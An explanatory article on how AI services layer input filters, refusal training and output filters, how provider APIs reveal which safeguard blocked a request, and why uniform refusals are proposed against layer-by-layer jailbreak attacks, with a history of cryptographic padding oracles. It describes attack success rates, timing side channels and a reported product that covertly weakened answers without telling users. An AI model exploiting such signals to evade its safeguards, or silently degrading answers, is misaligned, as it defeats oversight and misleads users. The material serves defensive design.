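# Uniform refusal responses: hiding which AI safeguard blocked a request

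## What happens when an AI service blocks a request?

Commercial AI services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text one small piece (a "token") at a time. The companies behind them train the models to decline requests for help with certain things, such as biological weapons and computer intrusion. People keep finding "jailbreaks", ways of asking that get the model to answer anyway, so companies have added automatic filters that check what goes into the model and what comes out. A request now has to get past several layers of safeguards, any of which can block it.

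A uniform refusal is a reply to a blocked request that is the same, or statistically indistinguishable, whichever layer of safeguards blocked it. Attackers learn a little from each failed attempt, and it helps them to know which layer stopped them. Uniform refusals make them guess which layer it was.

### The path of one request

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) lists the three usual safeguards: filters on incoming requests, training that makes the model decline, and filters on the answer before the user sees it. Security engineers call this layering defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model. Every layer has gaps, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and engineers hope the gaps do not line up.

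Suppose someone about to clean a bathroom asks an AI service, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" This is a sensible safety question, but it could be read uncharitably as asking how to make poisonous gas at home.

The request first goes through the input filter. This is a classifier, a program that reads a text and returns a score for how likely it is to be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, in which the classifier is itself a language model, trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow and what to restrict. The list allows explaining the properties of household chemicals but not help with purifying restricted chemicals, so a good filter should let the cleaning question through. If the score is too high anyway, the service stops there and the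 user gets no answer text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for software developers, shows what a program receives after such a block: an empty content field, a count of zero output tokens and a marker that the reply is a refusal.

If the request passes, the model reads it and may itself refuse. The model writes each refusal afresh, so the wording varies. Anthropic's interface returns such a refusal as a standard text response, according to the company's *Handle streaming refusals*. A program that checks only for the refusal marker would therefore treat the refusal as an answer.

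If the model answers, the output filter checks its text. Some output filters wait for the complete text, but chat services mostly show text as the model produces it, which isn't possible if the filter has to wait. Sharma and colleagues' output filter therefore estimates at every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the service stops the stream as soon as the estimate crosses a threshold. The person in the bathroom would see two sentences about bleach before the answer stopped. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, an implementation error delayed the cutoff, letting through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

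The boundary between the two filters has since blurred. An answer can look harmless until it is read with the question that prompted it, so a filter that checks only the answer will miss it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaces the input filter with an "exchange classifier", which first evaluates the request alone and then evaluates the answer in batches, together with the request. The production version has two stages. A calculation that needs very little compute checks the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines the decision. In a system like this, "input filter" and "output filter" partly refer to the same machinery acting at different times. The user can still tell when a block happened, because it either comes before the answer starts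 or cuts the answer off.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, the research paper behind the *Layered AI Defenses* summary, write the arrangement as one rule. Let *f*(*q*) be the input filter's score for the request *q*, and *g*(*r*) the output filter's score for the model's response *r*, both between 0 and 1. The service sets a threshold for each, *s* and *t*. It releases *r* only if

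*f*(*q*) < *s* and *g*(*r*) < *t*

and otherwise returns, for example, an empty string. The rule has no term for a model refusal, because a refusal is simply one of the responses the model might give. For the user to get an actual answer, a further condition has to hold: *r* must not itself decline. (With a streaming filter, *g* must also stay below *t* for every opening stretch of *r*, and not just for the whole.)

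The model's refusals pass the output filter. For one plainly harmful test request, McKenzie and colleagues report an input score of 1.0000, the maximum. When the model received the same request, it declined, and the output filter scored that reply at 0.0007, far below its threshold of about 0.011. So under the formal rule, the two filters already give identical replies, and only the model's refusal differs, since it is written in sentences. The filters can be told apart mainly by timing, because the output filter cannot act until the model has written something.

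### Thresholds and false positives

How strict a threshold of 0.011 is, on a scale that runs to 1, depends on how many harmless requests score above it. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive, and no threshold removes them all, because the scores of harmless and harmful requests overlap. If the cleaning question scores 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 blocks it, along with every other request that scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Lowering a threshold can only add to the set of blocked requests, so the filter catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

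Developers using Google's Gemini programming interface can choose how much content to block in categories such as harassment and hate speech. According to Google's documentation, *Safety settings*, "block few" blocks content with a high probability of being unsafe, "block some" extends this to medium probability, and "block most" extends it to low probability. The settings are based on the probability that content is unsafe, not on how bad the harm would be. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". A filter may assign the first sentence a higher probability of being unsafe even if a reader finds the second worse.

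Designers usually choose thresholds based on how many false positives they can tolerate. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their two filters and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits, including a rise of no more than half a percentage point in false positives on a collection of real multi-turn conversations. McKenzie and colleagues ran 4,000 harmless queries through their experimental pipeline and set the thresholds so that it refused no more than 15% of them, with the two filters contributing about equally to the refusals. They call that rate impractically high for most uses, but accepted it because it favoured the defence in a test of whether attackers could still get through.

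A very strict safeguard can refuse a large share of requests. Anthropic put robustness first in the prototype that it opened to invited attackers, and the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. A later version raised refusals there by 0.38 percentage points. Looser thresholds were not the only reason for the difference, because the later filters covered only chemical weapons and had learned from many more examples of harmless text. When the improved method was applied to the prototype's broader list of topics, the figure was about 1.74%. A better classifier can reduce both wrongful blocks and missed attacks, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. By the winter of 2025–26, the production system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic. That figure includes justified blocks,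 so the share of traffic wrongly flagged was smaller.

An average like this doesn't show which users the errors affect most. Sharma and colleagues found the increase in false positives more noticeable on chemistry questions. OpenAI warns developers in *Cybersecurity checks* that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, and Anthropic gives similar warnings about its filters for cybersecurity, biology and machine learning.

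Adding layers, like tightening them, blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with assumed probabilities. The model refuses a certain type of attack 60% of the time, the input filter stops it 70% of the time and the output filter 50%. The attack gets through all three 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5), compared with 40% for the model alone. With both filters in place, the pipeline wrongly blocks 4.9% of legitimate requests.

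Multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if each layer has a chance to catch the attack and the layers fail independently. Still, measurements on a real system also show attacks succeeding less often as layers are added. On a sample of requests from Anthropic's exercise, Sharma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with refusal training alone, 2% with an input filter added and 0.5% with both filters.

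### What an attacker can see

Anyone whose request is blocked, even an innocent one, would like to know which safeguard blocked it. How much they can find out depends on what the service reveals, and McKenzie and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

With **separable** access, a person can run each component individually. Our cleaner could submit the question to the input filter alone and read the verdict, then put the same question to the model without any filters. The paper points out that full separable access is unrealistic for an attacker, since anyone who can run the bare model has no need to defeat the filters. Partial versions do exist, however. OpenAI offers a moderation filter as a separate service, and an attacker may have full access to a similar pipeline and practise there.

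With **semi-separable** access, the cleaner can only send the question to the whole service, but can tell from the reply which layer blocked it. A fixed notice suggests a filter, and a politely worded paragraph suggests the model. Even when the wording doesn't reveal the layer, the delay may, because a block by the input filter can arrive sooner than one that comes after the model has written something. McKenzie and colleagues treat this as the realistic case and give the interface to Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, as an example.

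With **inseparable** access, the cleaner sends the question and gets a refusal that doesn't reveal which of the three layers blocked it. Developers may not be able to achieve this, according to the paper, because attackers in other areas of computing have often recovered hidden information from side channels, which are unintended signals such as response time.

These levels describe whether someone can tell the components apart, not how much detail each one reveals. With "black-box" access, an attacker sees only a yes or a no from a filter, while with "white-box" access, the attacker can read its exact scores. An attacker with semi-separable, black-box access therefore sees only which layer ended each attempt.

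A uniform refusal is meant to reduce an attacker's access from semi-separable to inseparable. It doesn't stop the attacker from testing a filter that the company also sells separately, or from practicing on a substitute system. For those cases, McKenzie and colleagues recommend keeping production filters separate from any publicly available model.

### The recommendation, and what it leaves open

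The July 2025 summary advises developers to "avoid revealing which component blocked a request" by keeping response times and formats consistent across all types of rejection. The paper states in one place that developers can prevent the layer-by-layer version of the attack if the attacker cannot identify the blocking component, and in another that making refusals look similar "would make attack harder". The weaker claim is safer, because the team's attack succeeded on 71% of harmful test requests when the attacker knew which layer had blocked a request, and a variant prepared on a substitute system still succeeded on 33%. The paper also describes briefly how a service might make its refusals match, for example by having the model write the refusal after a filter blocks a request.

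A service could hide which layer blocked a request and still give the policy reason, meaning the subject that triggered the block. Google's interface comes close to this with its error code "safety", which covers both blocked requests and blocked responses. A developer who receives it knows that a safety filter acted, but can't tell from the code whether it blocked the request or the response. Reasons can also reveal the layer. Google's codes "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist" apply only to inputs, so a developer who receives one knows where the request stopped. Anthropic labels many filter blocks with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" but adds no such label when the model declines in prose, so a developer who sees a label knows that the block didn't come from the model. A provider that wanted to give reasons without revealing the layer would have to attach the same labels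 to every kind of block, including model refusals.

Hiding that a safeguard acted at all is a different policy, which Anthropic tried in 2026 with Claude Fable 5. The model's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, disclosed safeguards that made it less effective at helping to develop rival AI systems. Users got no notice, so they could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from the best answer the model could give. After an outcry, Anthropic told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible, as Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

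A person who receives a uniform refusal can still tell that their request was refused. A service also doesn't have to end the exchange when it blocks a request. When a filter stops certain requests to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's apps by default pass them to a less capable fallback model, which may answer instead. The user sees a notice of the switch and the name of the model that replied, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

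## What do commercial AI services tell developers about a block?

When an AI service blocks a request, people using a chat app see a short notice, but developers who build products on the same models see more. Their programs send requests through an application programming interface (API) and receive replies as structured data. Anyone who can open an account can read that data, including attackers, so its format largely determines what an attacker learns from a blocked request.

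Every reply carries an HTTP status code, a three-digit number that web servers use to report how a request went. A code of 200 means success, and 400 means the server rejected the request as faulty. The body of the reply contains named fields, one of which usually gives the reason the model stopped writing, such as reaching the end of its answer or hitting a length limit. A service can signal a block through the status code or these fields, and several use both, depending on what was blocked.

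The table compares five providers. Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, which sells access to OpenAI's models among others, and Bedrock is Amazon's service that sells access to models from several companies. Google has two rows because it documents two interfaces. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the older one. The rows for Azure, Bedrock and OpenAI show the formats from 2025.

| Service | Status code | Fields returned | Do input and output blocks differ? | Does a model refusal look different? | Is a policy category named? |
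|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (November 2026) | 200 for classifier blocks, 400 for failed input checks | Stop reason "refusal", category, explanation, token counts | Yes, by whether any output came first | Yes, it is ordinary text (a June tutorial disagrees) | Yes, one of five, or none |
| Google, Interactions API (October 2026) | 400 | Error code and message | Partly: "safety" covers both, three other codes mean input | Yes, it is ordinary text | Only broadly |
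| Google, older API | 200 | Block reason for a prompt; finish reason and scores for an answer | Yes, they use separate fields | Yes, it is ordinary text | Yes for answers, broadly for prompts |
| Azure (2025) | 400 for a prompt, 200 for an answer | Error details for a prompt; finish reason "content_filter" for an answer | Yes | Yes, it is ordinary text | Yes, with a severity level |
| Bedrock Guardrails (2025) | 200 | Stop reason "guardrail_intervened", the developer's own message, optional trace | In the trace, or if the developer's messages differ | Yes, it is ordinary text | In the trace |
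| OpenAI (2025) | 400 for some flagged prompts, 200 for a filtered answer | Error code "invalid_prompt"; finish reason "content_filter" | Yes | Yes, it is text or has its own field | No |

On all of these services, developers can normally tell a refusal written by the model from a block by a filter. On most, they can also tell whether a filter blocked the request or the answer. McKenzie and colleagues would call this semi-separable access. Developers don't need to measure response times to make these distinctions, because the providers document the differences.

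### Anthropic's three formats

Anthropic lists three types of refusal, each with its own format. When a classifier intervenes, the reply has status 200 and the stop reason "refusal". When the input fails a validation or copyright check, the API returns an error with status 400. When the model itself declines, the developer gets ordinary text.

Classifier blocks come with the most detail. Next to the stop reason, the API returns a policy category and a sentence of explanation. Anthropic had five categories in November 2026:

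- "cyber", for help with malware or break-ins
- "bio", for biological harm
- "frontier_llm", for help with building rival AI models
- "reasoning_extraction", for requests that the model write out its internal reasoning
- "general_harms", for other areas of the usage policy

If a block fits none of these, the category is null, meaning empty. Anthropic advises developers to display the explanation but not to write programs that depend on its wording, because the wording may change.

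A developer can also see when the block happened. If it came before any output, the content is empty. If the classifier acted midway, a developer who streams responses has already received part of an answer, which Anthropic says to discard. No field identifies whether the input filter or the output filter blocked the request. An exchange classifier works at both stages, so the timing shows the stage of the block more reliably than it shows which component was responsible.

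Anthropic has also published a conflicting account of the third format. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a tutorial dated 9 June 2026, the day of the model's release, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) distinguish classifier blocks from the model's own refusals but write that both carry the stop reason "refusal". In their account, developers use the category to identify which classifier acted. If so, a program could not distinguish a model refusal from a classifier block with an empty category.

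The November documentation is probably the better guide to the current interface because it is newer and its pages are mostly consistent. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* attributes the "refusal" stop reason to safety classifiers, although its summary table uses the looser phrase "Claude declined to respond". Checking the stop reason on a request that the model declines but no classifier flags would settle whether "refusal" also covers the model's own refusals. The tutorial and the reference documentation also differ on how the API signals a switch to another model.

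The tutorial may have described a change that Anthropic was planning. In September 2025, Anthropic told developers that future versions of the API would extend the "refusal" stop reason to every type of refusal. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* repeated this in May 2026. By November, Anthropic said instead that the API "continues to consolidate" refusal handling in this way, but still listed the same three formats.

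Finishing that work would bring Anthropic closer to a uniform refusal, although the company presents it as a way to simplify developers' code. Developers could still recognize most classifier blocks by their category unless the model's own refusals received categories too.

### When another model answers

A developer can also have a blocked request sent to a fallback model. Anthropic's apps do this by default, but on the API a developer has to ask for it in each request, either naming up to three models or leaving the choice to Anthropic. If a classifier blocks the request, the API runs it on the next model and returns a single reply. That reply looks like a success, with an ordinary stop reason and no refusal details.

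Several other parts of the reply reveal the switch:

- The model field names the model that answered.
- A "fallback" block in the content marks where one model's output gives way to the next. It names both models and the category of the refusal.
- A usage record lists every attempt with its token counts. In Anthropic's example, Fable 5 read 535 tokens and wrote none, and then Opus 4.8 wrote an answer of 264 tokens.

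Only a classifier block triggers the fallback. If the November documentation is right about model refusals, an answer from the second model means a classifier blocked the request, while a polite refusal from the first model means that model refused because of its training. The fallback helps users whose harmless requests were blocked, but it also lets an attacker work out which layer acted.

The usage record can show that a classifier blocked a response partway through. If a classifier interrupts Fable 5 halfway through an answer and the developer has not asked for streaming, the API drops the unfinished text and the fallback model starts over. The content then looks the same as if the classifier had blocked the request at the start, but the usage record still counts the tokens that Fable 5 wrote. With streaming, a block before any output delays the start of the reply, because the developer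 has to wait for the first model's attempt to fail.

In their tutorial, Bricken and colleagues call this last kind of switch invisible and say that no event in the stream marks it. According to Anthropic's reference page from the same month and its November version, however, the fallback block arrives first in the stream. Even according to the tutorial, a developer can find the switch in the usage record.

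For about an hour after a switch, the API sends later requests in the conversation straight to the model that took over. The replies contain no fallback block because no model declined the requests, but the model field and the usage record still show which model answered.

An app user who sees the fallback model's name could also often guess which classifier blocked the request. Anthropic sends blocked biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5 and 5.1 to Opus 5, and blocked offensive hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't publish the full routing for each model through its API. It recommends no fallback for "reasoning_extraction", and the refusal stands.

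App users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a block pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory, so text the user never typed can cause a block. A notice that names the new model doesn't identify the text that caused the block.

### Google's old and new formats

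Google's older interface reports blocked prompts and blocked answers differently. According to Google, when a filter blocks the prompt, the reply has no answer field and gives the reason in a field called "promptFeedback". When a filter blocks the answer, the answer field is present but has no content, and the reason appears in "finishReason". The list of finish reasons has no entry for a refusal written by the model, so such a refusal would presumably end with "STOP", like any other completed answer.

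The older interface can also return the filter's scores. In Google's example of a blocked answer, the dangerous content filter returns a probability score of 0.95422274 and a severity score of 0.43398145. The reply also includes scores for hate speech, harassment and sexual content, none of which caused the block. Someone could send several versions of a request and compare the scores to see which came closer to passing. This reveals much more than which layer acted, and for that one filter it is close to what the previous section called white-box access.

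The scores are available only under certain settings. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, the adjustable filters are off by default, and a filter that is off returns no scores. Another setting returns scores without blocking anything, but Google restricts who can use it. Developers get much less information when a prompt is blocked. They receive either a code for prohibited content, which usually means child sexual abuse material, or a code for an unspecified or other reason.

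In *Gemini Interactions API*, Google recommends a newer interface for all new projects. This interface returns a status 400 error with the code "safety" for both blocked prompts and blocked answers. Google describes the error as a code and a message, with no field for scores. The sample message mentions only "safety violations (harmful content)", so the developer doesn't learn whether the problem was, for example, harassment or hate speech.

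The input-only codes, "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist", are more revealing, and Google begins the message for each with "Input blocked:". Google's July 2026 error reference instead describes "prohibited_content" and "blocklist" as blocks of the model's output, and it doesn't list "jailbreak". The October page is newer and more specific, so it is safer to rely on.

The July list also includes the code "content_blocked", which means that the request was blocked for an unspecified policy reason. This is the closest the new interface comes to a uniform refusal, but Google uses it only for blocks that the specific codes don't cover.

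Google's testing site, AI Studio, shows some of what the new error format omits. Developers can hover over "Content blocked" to see the harm category and its probability. Reading these by hand is slower than collecting them with a program, which matters more to someone running thousands of attempts than to someone trying to understand a single block.

### Azure, Bedrock and OpenAI

In 2025, Azure's response format showed whether the filter had blocked the prompt or the answer. A filtered prompt produced an error with status 400, the code "content_filter", and a list of harm categories with the severity the filter had assigned to each. A filtered answer produced a normal reply with status 200 and the finish reason "content_filter", with some or all of the text missing. An attacker could tell the two apart from the status code alone. A developer whose program checked only for errors would have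 missed filtered answers.

On Bedrock, developers can add a set of filters called Guardrails and choose what those filters block. They also write the notices that users see, one for blocked requests and one for blocked answers, and can use the same text for both. In 2025, the stop reason was "guardrail_intervened" in both cases. Developers could also switch on a trace that listed the findings for the input and the output separately. They could therefore keep the trace for themselves while showing users a notice that did not reveal which filter had acted.

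Blocks on Bedrock can also come from the company that made the model. When Claude Fable 5 declines a request there, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, returns Anthropic's own fields, including a category such as "cyber" and an explanation that refers to Anthropic's usage policy. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has separate stop reasons for guardrail interventions, content filtered by safety mechanisms, and refusals. A program that uses it can handle blocks by the developer's own filters differently from blocks by the model provider's.

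OpenAI went furthest in marking the model's own refusals. Since 2024, developers have been able to require that an answer follow a fixed data format. A refusal in prose would break that format, so OpenAI's API returns it in a separate field called "refusal". If the developer doesn't require a format, the refusal is returned as ordinary text. In 2025, when a filter removed part of an answer, the API returned the finish reason "content_filter". Some of OpenAI's reasoning models rejected flagged prompts with the error "invalid_prompt" and a message that mentioned the usage policy without naming a category.

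### Whose filter is it?

How much these details help an attacker depends on who runs the filter and whom it is meant to stop. Suppose the developer of a homework app for children sets Google's filter for sexual content to "block most". The developer is the defender, and any attacker is one of the app's users. Detailed scores help the developer choose a sensible threshold, and they help an attacker only if the app passes them on.

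Other safeguards are meant to stop customers themselves from misusing the model. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes input and output filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer may be the attacker, in which case whatever the API returns goes to the person the filter is meant to stop.

Google has both adjustable filters and built-in protections against content that endangers children. No setting turns off the built-in protections. In the older interface, the adjustable filters can return detailed scores, while a prompt blocked by the built-in protections gets only a reason code. Google thus gives developers more information about the filters they control, where disclosing it does the least damage.

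Anthropic's detailed labels, by contrast, come from its own safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and that Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company still promised to notify users whenever it blocked a request.

The same post helps explain why a provider might accept that risk. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. For Fable 5, it made this safety margin much larger than for any earlier model. Many people who receive a "cyber" label will therefore be programmers doing ordinary work, who need to know why their request failed.

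Attackers often reach a model through a developer's product. If a company runs a product on Claude and a customer tries to misuse it, the company decides what that customer sees. It could replace every refusal with the same notice, even though Anthropic's API returns the category to the company. The customer would learn less from the product but could still open an account with Anthropic and read the category labels directly.

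According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, since October 2026 developers have been able to tell Anthropic which of their customers each request is for, so that it can ban one customer instead of the developer's whole organisation. The developer can then look up whether Anthropic has restricted that customer. Anthropic can restrict a customer because of a pattern of use that no single reply reveals.

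Organisations that use Claude for their own staff can add a filter too. Since August 2026, enterprise customers have been able to use their own security server to approve or deny each prompt before the model runs. Claude records every denial in the organisation's activity log, so the organisation, which is the defender here, receives the full record.

### More detail from Anthropic, less from Google's new interface

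Anthropic's API has become much more informative since 2025. In September of that year, a developer whose request triggered a classifier got the stop reason "refusal", any text already written and the token counts, but no category or explanation. This was still true in early May 2026, when Anthropic suggested that developers who often got refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try Haiku 4.5, which had different restrictions.

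The company then quickly added detail. On 28 May 2026 it publicly documented the explanation field and the categories "cyber" and "bio". On 9 June it released Fable 5 with the category "reasoning_extraction" and the option of a fallback model. In July it began offering to choose the fallback based on the refusal category. In June the fallback block included only the names of the two models, but by November it also included the category that had triggered the switch.

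The category "frontier_llm" came out of the dispute over Fable 5's hidden safeguards. The launch-day tutorial doesn't list it because the safeguard was still hidden. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Within days of the release, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason.

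Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation of the original decision, which is close to the argument for uniform refusals: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time. The company said that hidden safeguards could be narrower, which let it release the model sooner with very few false positives. It still concluded that users should be able to see which safeguards it had in place and why. It chose to disclose the category of a block as well as the fact that a request was blocked, although a uniform refusal would have disclosed only that fact.

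Developers who move from Google's older interface to the new one lose the scores and the separate fields for prompts and answers. The new interface's codes for particular kinds of blocked input replace only some of this detail. Google promotes the new interface for its handling of agents, stored state and real-time conversation, so the loss of detail may be a side effect of a simpler error format. The loss gives Google's filters only limited protection, because the older interface is still documented, with sample code for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and an attacker can use whichever interface reveals more.

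Bedrock now tells developers more about blocked Claude requests, because Amazon passes on the categories and explanations that Anthropic introduced in 2026. The formats described here for Azure, OpenAI and Bedrock's own Guardrails date from 2025, so they don't show whether those services now disclose more or less.

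## What did cryptography learn from error messages that said too much?

Engineers who secure internet connections faced a similar problem about 25 years ago. Servers have to reject damaged encrypted messages, and they used to send different errors for different kinds of damage. Researchers found that an attacker could decrypt a message without the key by sending altered copies and noting which error came back. Engineers made the errors identical, but attackers could still tell the kinds of damage apart by timing the server's replies, and the main standard didn't remove the underlying weakness until 2018.

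Cryptographers call a system an oracle if its replies let an attacker test guesses about something hidden. These servers were oracles for the contents of encrypted messages. If an AI service's refusals show which layer blocked a request, the service is an oracle for whether the request got past the input filter.

### How an error message can decrypt a password

A block cipher uses a secret key to encrypt data in blocks of a fixed size, such as eight bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255 and can stand for one letter.

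Most messages don't fill a whole number of blocks, so the sender adds padding. Under a common rule, a sender who needs *n* more bytes adds *n* bytes that each have the value *n*. For example, "hello" takes up five bytes of an eight-byte block, so the sender adds three bytes with the value 3. After decrypting, the receiver looks at the last byte to see how much to remove and checks that the padding is valid, meaning the message ends in 1, or 2 2, or 3 3 3, and so on.

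Vaudenay, in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002), showed that anyone who can find out whether this check passed can decrypt the message. His attack works on cipher block chaining (CBC), a common way of linking the blocks. Before encrypting a block, the sender combines it with the previous encrypted block using XOR (written ⊕), an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR twice with the same number restores the original. The receiver therefore computes

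message block = *D*(encrypted block) ⊕ previous encrypted block

where *D* is decryption with the secret key. An attacker on the network can't compute *D* but can copy both encrypted blocks and replace the previous one with something else. Flipping a bit there flips the same bit in the decrypted message.

Suppose a block of a password ends in "e", which computers store as 101, and the previous encrypted block ends in 200. *D* must then produce 173 in that position, because 173 ⊕ 200 = 101. The attacker knows only the 200 and proceeds as follows:

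1. The attacker sends the server a made-up block followed by the captured one. The server decrypts the captured block and combines it with the made-up one.
2. The attacker tries 0, 1, 2 and so on as the last byte of the made-up block. Nearly every attempt produces invalid padding, and the server reports a padding error.
3. When the attacker reaches 172, the decrypted message ends in 173 ⊕ 172 = 1. This is valid padding, so the padding error doesn't appear.
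4. The attacker computes 172 ⊕ 1 = 173, then 173 ⊕ 200 = 101, and has the letter "e".

Occasionally the padding is valid because the message happens to end in 2 2, or a longer sequence such as 3 3 3, instead of a single 1. The attacker can rule this out by changing the second-to-last byte, which makes the longer padding invalid but leaves a final 1 valid.

A byte has 256 possible values, so this takes about 128 guesses on average. The attacker then adjusts the made-up block so that the message ends in 2, and varies the byte before it until the server accepts 2 2. Repeating this for all eight bytes takes about 1,024 guesses. Guessing the whole block at once would involve 2⁶⁴ possibilities, or about 18 quintillion. The attack takes far fewer guesses because the server confirms each byte separately, so the guesses for each byte add up instead of multiplying. An attacker who can tell an AI service's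 safeguard layers apart hopes to reduce the work in a similar way.

Vaudenay found that neither other padding rules nor encrypting everything twice helped much. Under IPsec, another standard for secure connections, a receiver discards a badly padded message and only logs the error, but he thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could learn something even from the lack of a reaction.

### Two alerts become one

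Four years earlier, *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) had described much the same attack on a different kind of encryption. SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic, let a browser send the server a secret encrypted with RSA. Anyone could encrypt a message this way, but only the server could decrypt it. The decrypted data had to begin with the bytes 0 and 2, and the server sent an alert if the format was wrong.

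RSA lets an attacker turn the encryption of a hidden number *m* into the encryption of *m* × *s*, for any chosen *s*, without decrypting anything. If the server accepts the format of the result, the attacker knows that

2*B* ≤ (*m* × *s* mod *n*) < 3*B*

Here *n* is part of the server's public key, "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*, and *B* is the value of a 1 in the second byte. Each accepted *s* rules out many candidates for *m*, until only one remains. In Bleichenbacher's tests, this took between 300,000 and 2 million messages.

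Bleichenbacher warned that adding a second check, such as a digital signature, would not stop the attack if the server's error revealed which check had failed. He also warned that if a server verified the signature only when the format was right, it would take longer to reply to correctly formatted messages. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, tested three SSL servers for him. One checked only the format. Another made all the right checks but sent different alerts for different failures, so the attack still worked. Only the third leaked nothing through its alerts.

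TLS 1.0, the 1999 successor to SSL, nonetheless introduced separate alerts for two checks. The sender computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that depends on the message and a secret key and lets the receiver detect tampering. The sender then attaches the MAC, adds padding and encrypts the result, so the receiver has to process the padding before it can check the MAC. Invalid padding produced the alert "decryption_failed", while valid padding with a wrong MAC produced "bad_record_mac". An attacker's altered message would almost certainly fail one of the checks, and "bad_record_mac" meant that the attacker's guess about the padding was right.

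Two features of TLS limited the damage. It encrypted the alerts, so an attacker on the network couldn't read them. It also ended the connection and discarded the keys after either error, so the attacker got only one guess per connection. WTLS, a version for mobile phones, sent these alerts unencrypted and seldom ended the connection, which made it an ideal target for Vaudenay's attack.

Encrypting the alerts didn't fully hide them. OpenSSL's *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004) collects notes by Bodo Möller, a developer of the widely used encryption library. In 2001 he pointed out that servers might write the errors to a log file. An attacker who couldn't open the file might still see how much it grew and work out which error it had recorded. Möller called separate alerts "dangerous and arguably pointless", and OpenSSL began sending "bad_record_mac" for both failures that December.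 He made an exception for encrypted messages whose length is not a multiple of the block size, which a server may report because anyone can see that without the key.

The official standard changed more slowly. Dierks and Rescorla (2006), in *The TLS Protocol*, told servers to use "bad_record_mac" for both errors "to hide the specific type of the error", but the same document still permitted the old alert. Hoenes (2006), in *RFC Errata*, reported the contradiction within two months, and the standard's editors confirmed the correction in 2009. TLS 1.2 banned the old alert in 2008, but a library maintained by Mozilla continued to send it until someone filed a bug report.

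TLS 1.1 kept about 20 other alerts, including separate ones for expired, revoked and unsupported certificates. It merged only the errors whose difference depended on secret data.

### The errors still took different times

By 2003, OpenSSL sent the same encrypted alert for padding errors and MAC errors. Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues still recovered passwords by measuring how long the alert took to arrive (*Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*, 2003). The server stopped at once if the padding was wrong, but went on to compute the MAC if it was right. The researchers made their messages as long as TLS allowed so that this extra step took longer.

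On a local network, a padding error took about 21.6 milliseconds on average and a MAC error about 23.6. Individual times varied by almost as much as this difference, so one measurement wasn't enough. The attackers repeated each guess until they had enough evidence to accept or reject it. By their formulas, rejecting a wrong guess took four or five measurements and confirming a right one took about eight. The timing difference was easier to see in the OpenSSL version with the single alert than in earlier versions.

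Each measurement still used up a connection, so the attackers targeted an email program that repeatedly logged in with the same password. The program detected the errors but kept logging in. Canvel and colleagues calculated that an eight-letter password from a dictionary required 166 connections for a 50% chance of success. That takes about half an hour if the program checks five folders every minute. A random eight-byte block would have required 4,239 connections.

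OpenSSL fixed the problem by computing a MAC even when the padding was wrong. The 2006 standard required all servers to take essentially the same time for both errors. Since a message with invalid padding has no clear end, Dierks and Rescorla suggested treating it as if it had no padding. They acknowledged that this left a small timing difference, because a MAC takes longer to compute for a longer message, but they didn't believe attackers could exploit it.

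*Lucky Thirteen* (AlFardan and Paterson, 2013) showed that attackers could exploit the remaining timing difference. The hash functions behind the MAC process a message in 64-byte pieces, so removing a little padding can leave one fewer piece to process. This saves a few hundred processor cycles, well under a millionth of a second. The input also includes a 13-byte header, which gave the attack its name and happens to put the boundary between pieces in a useful place for the attacker.

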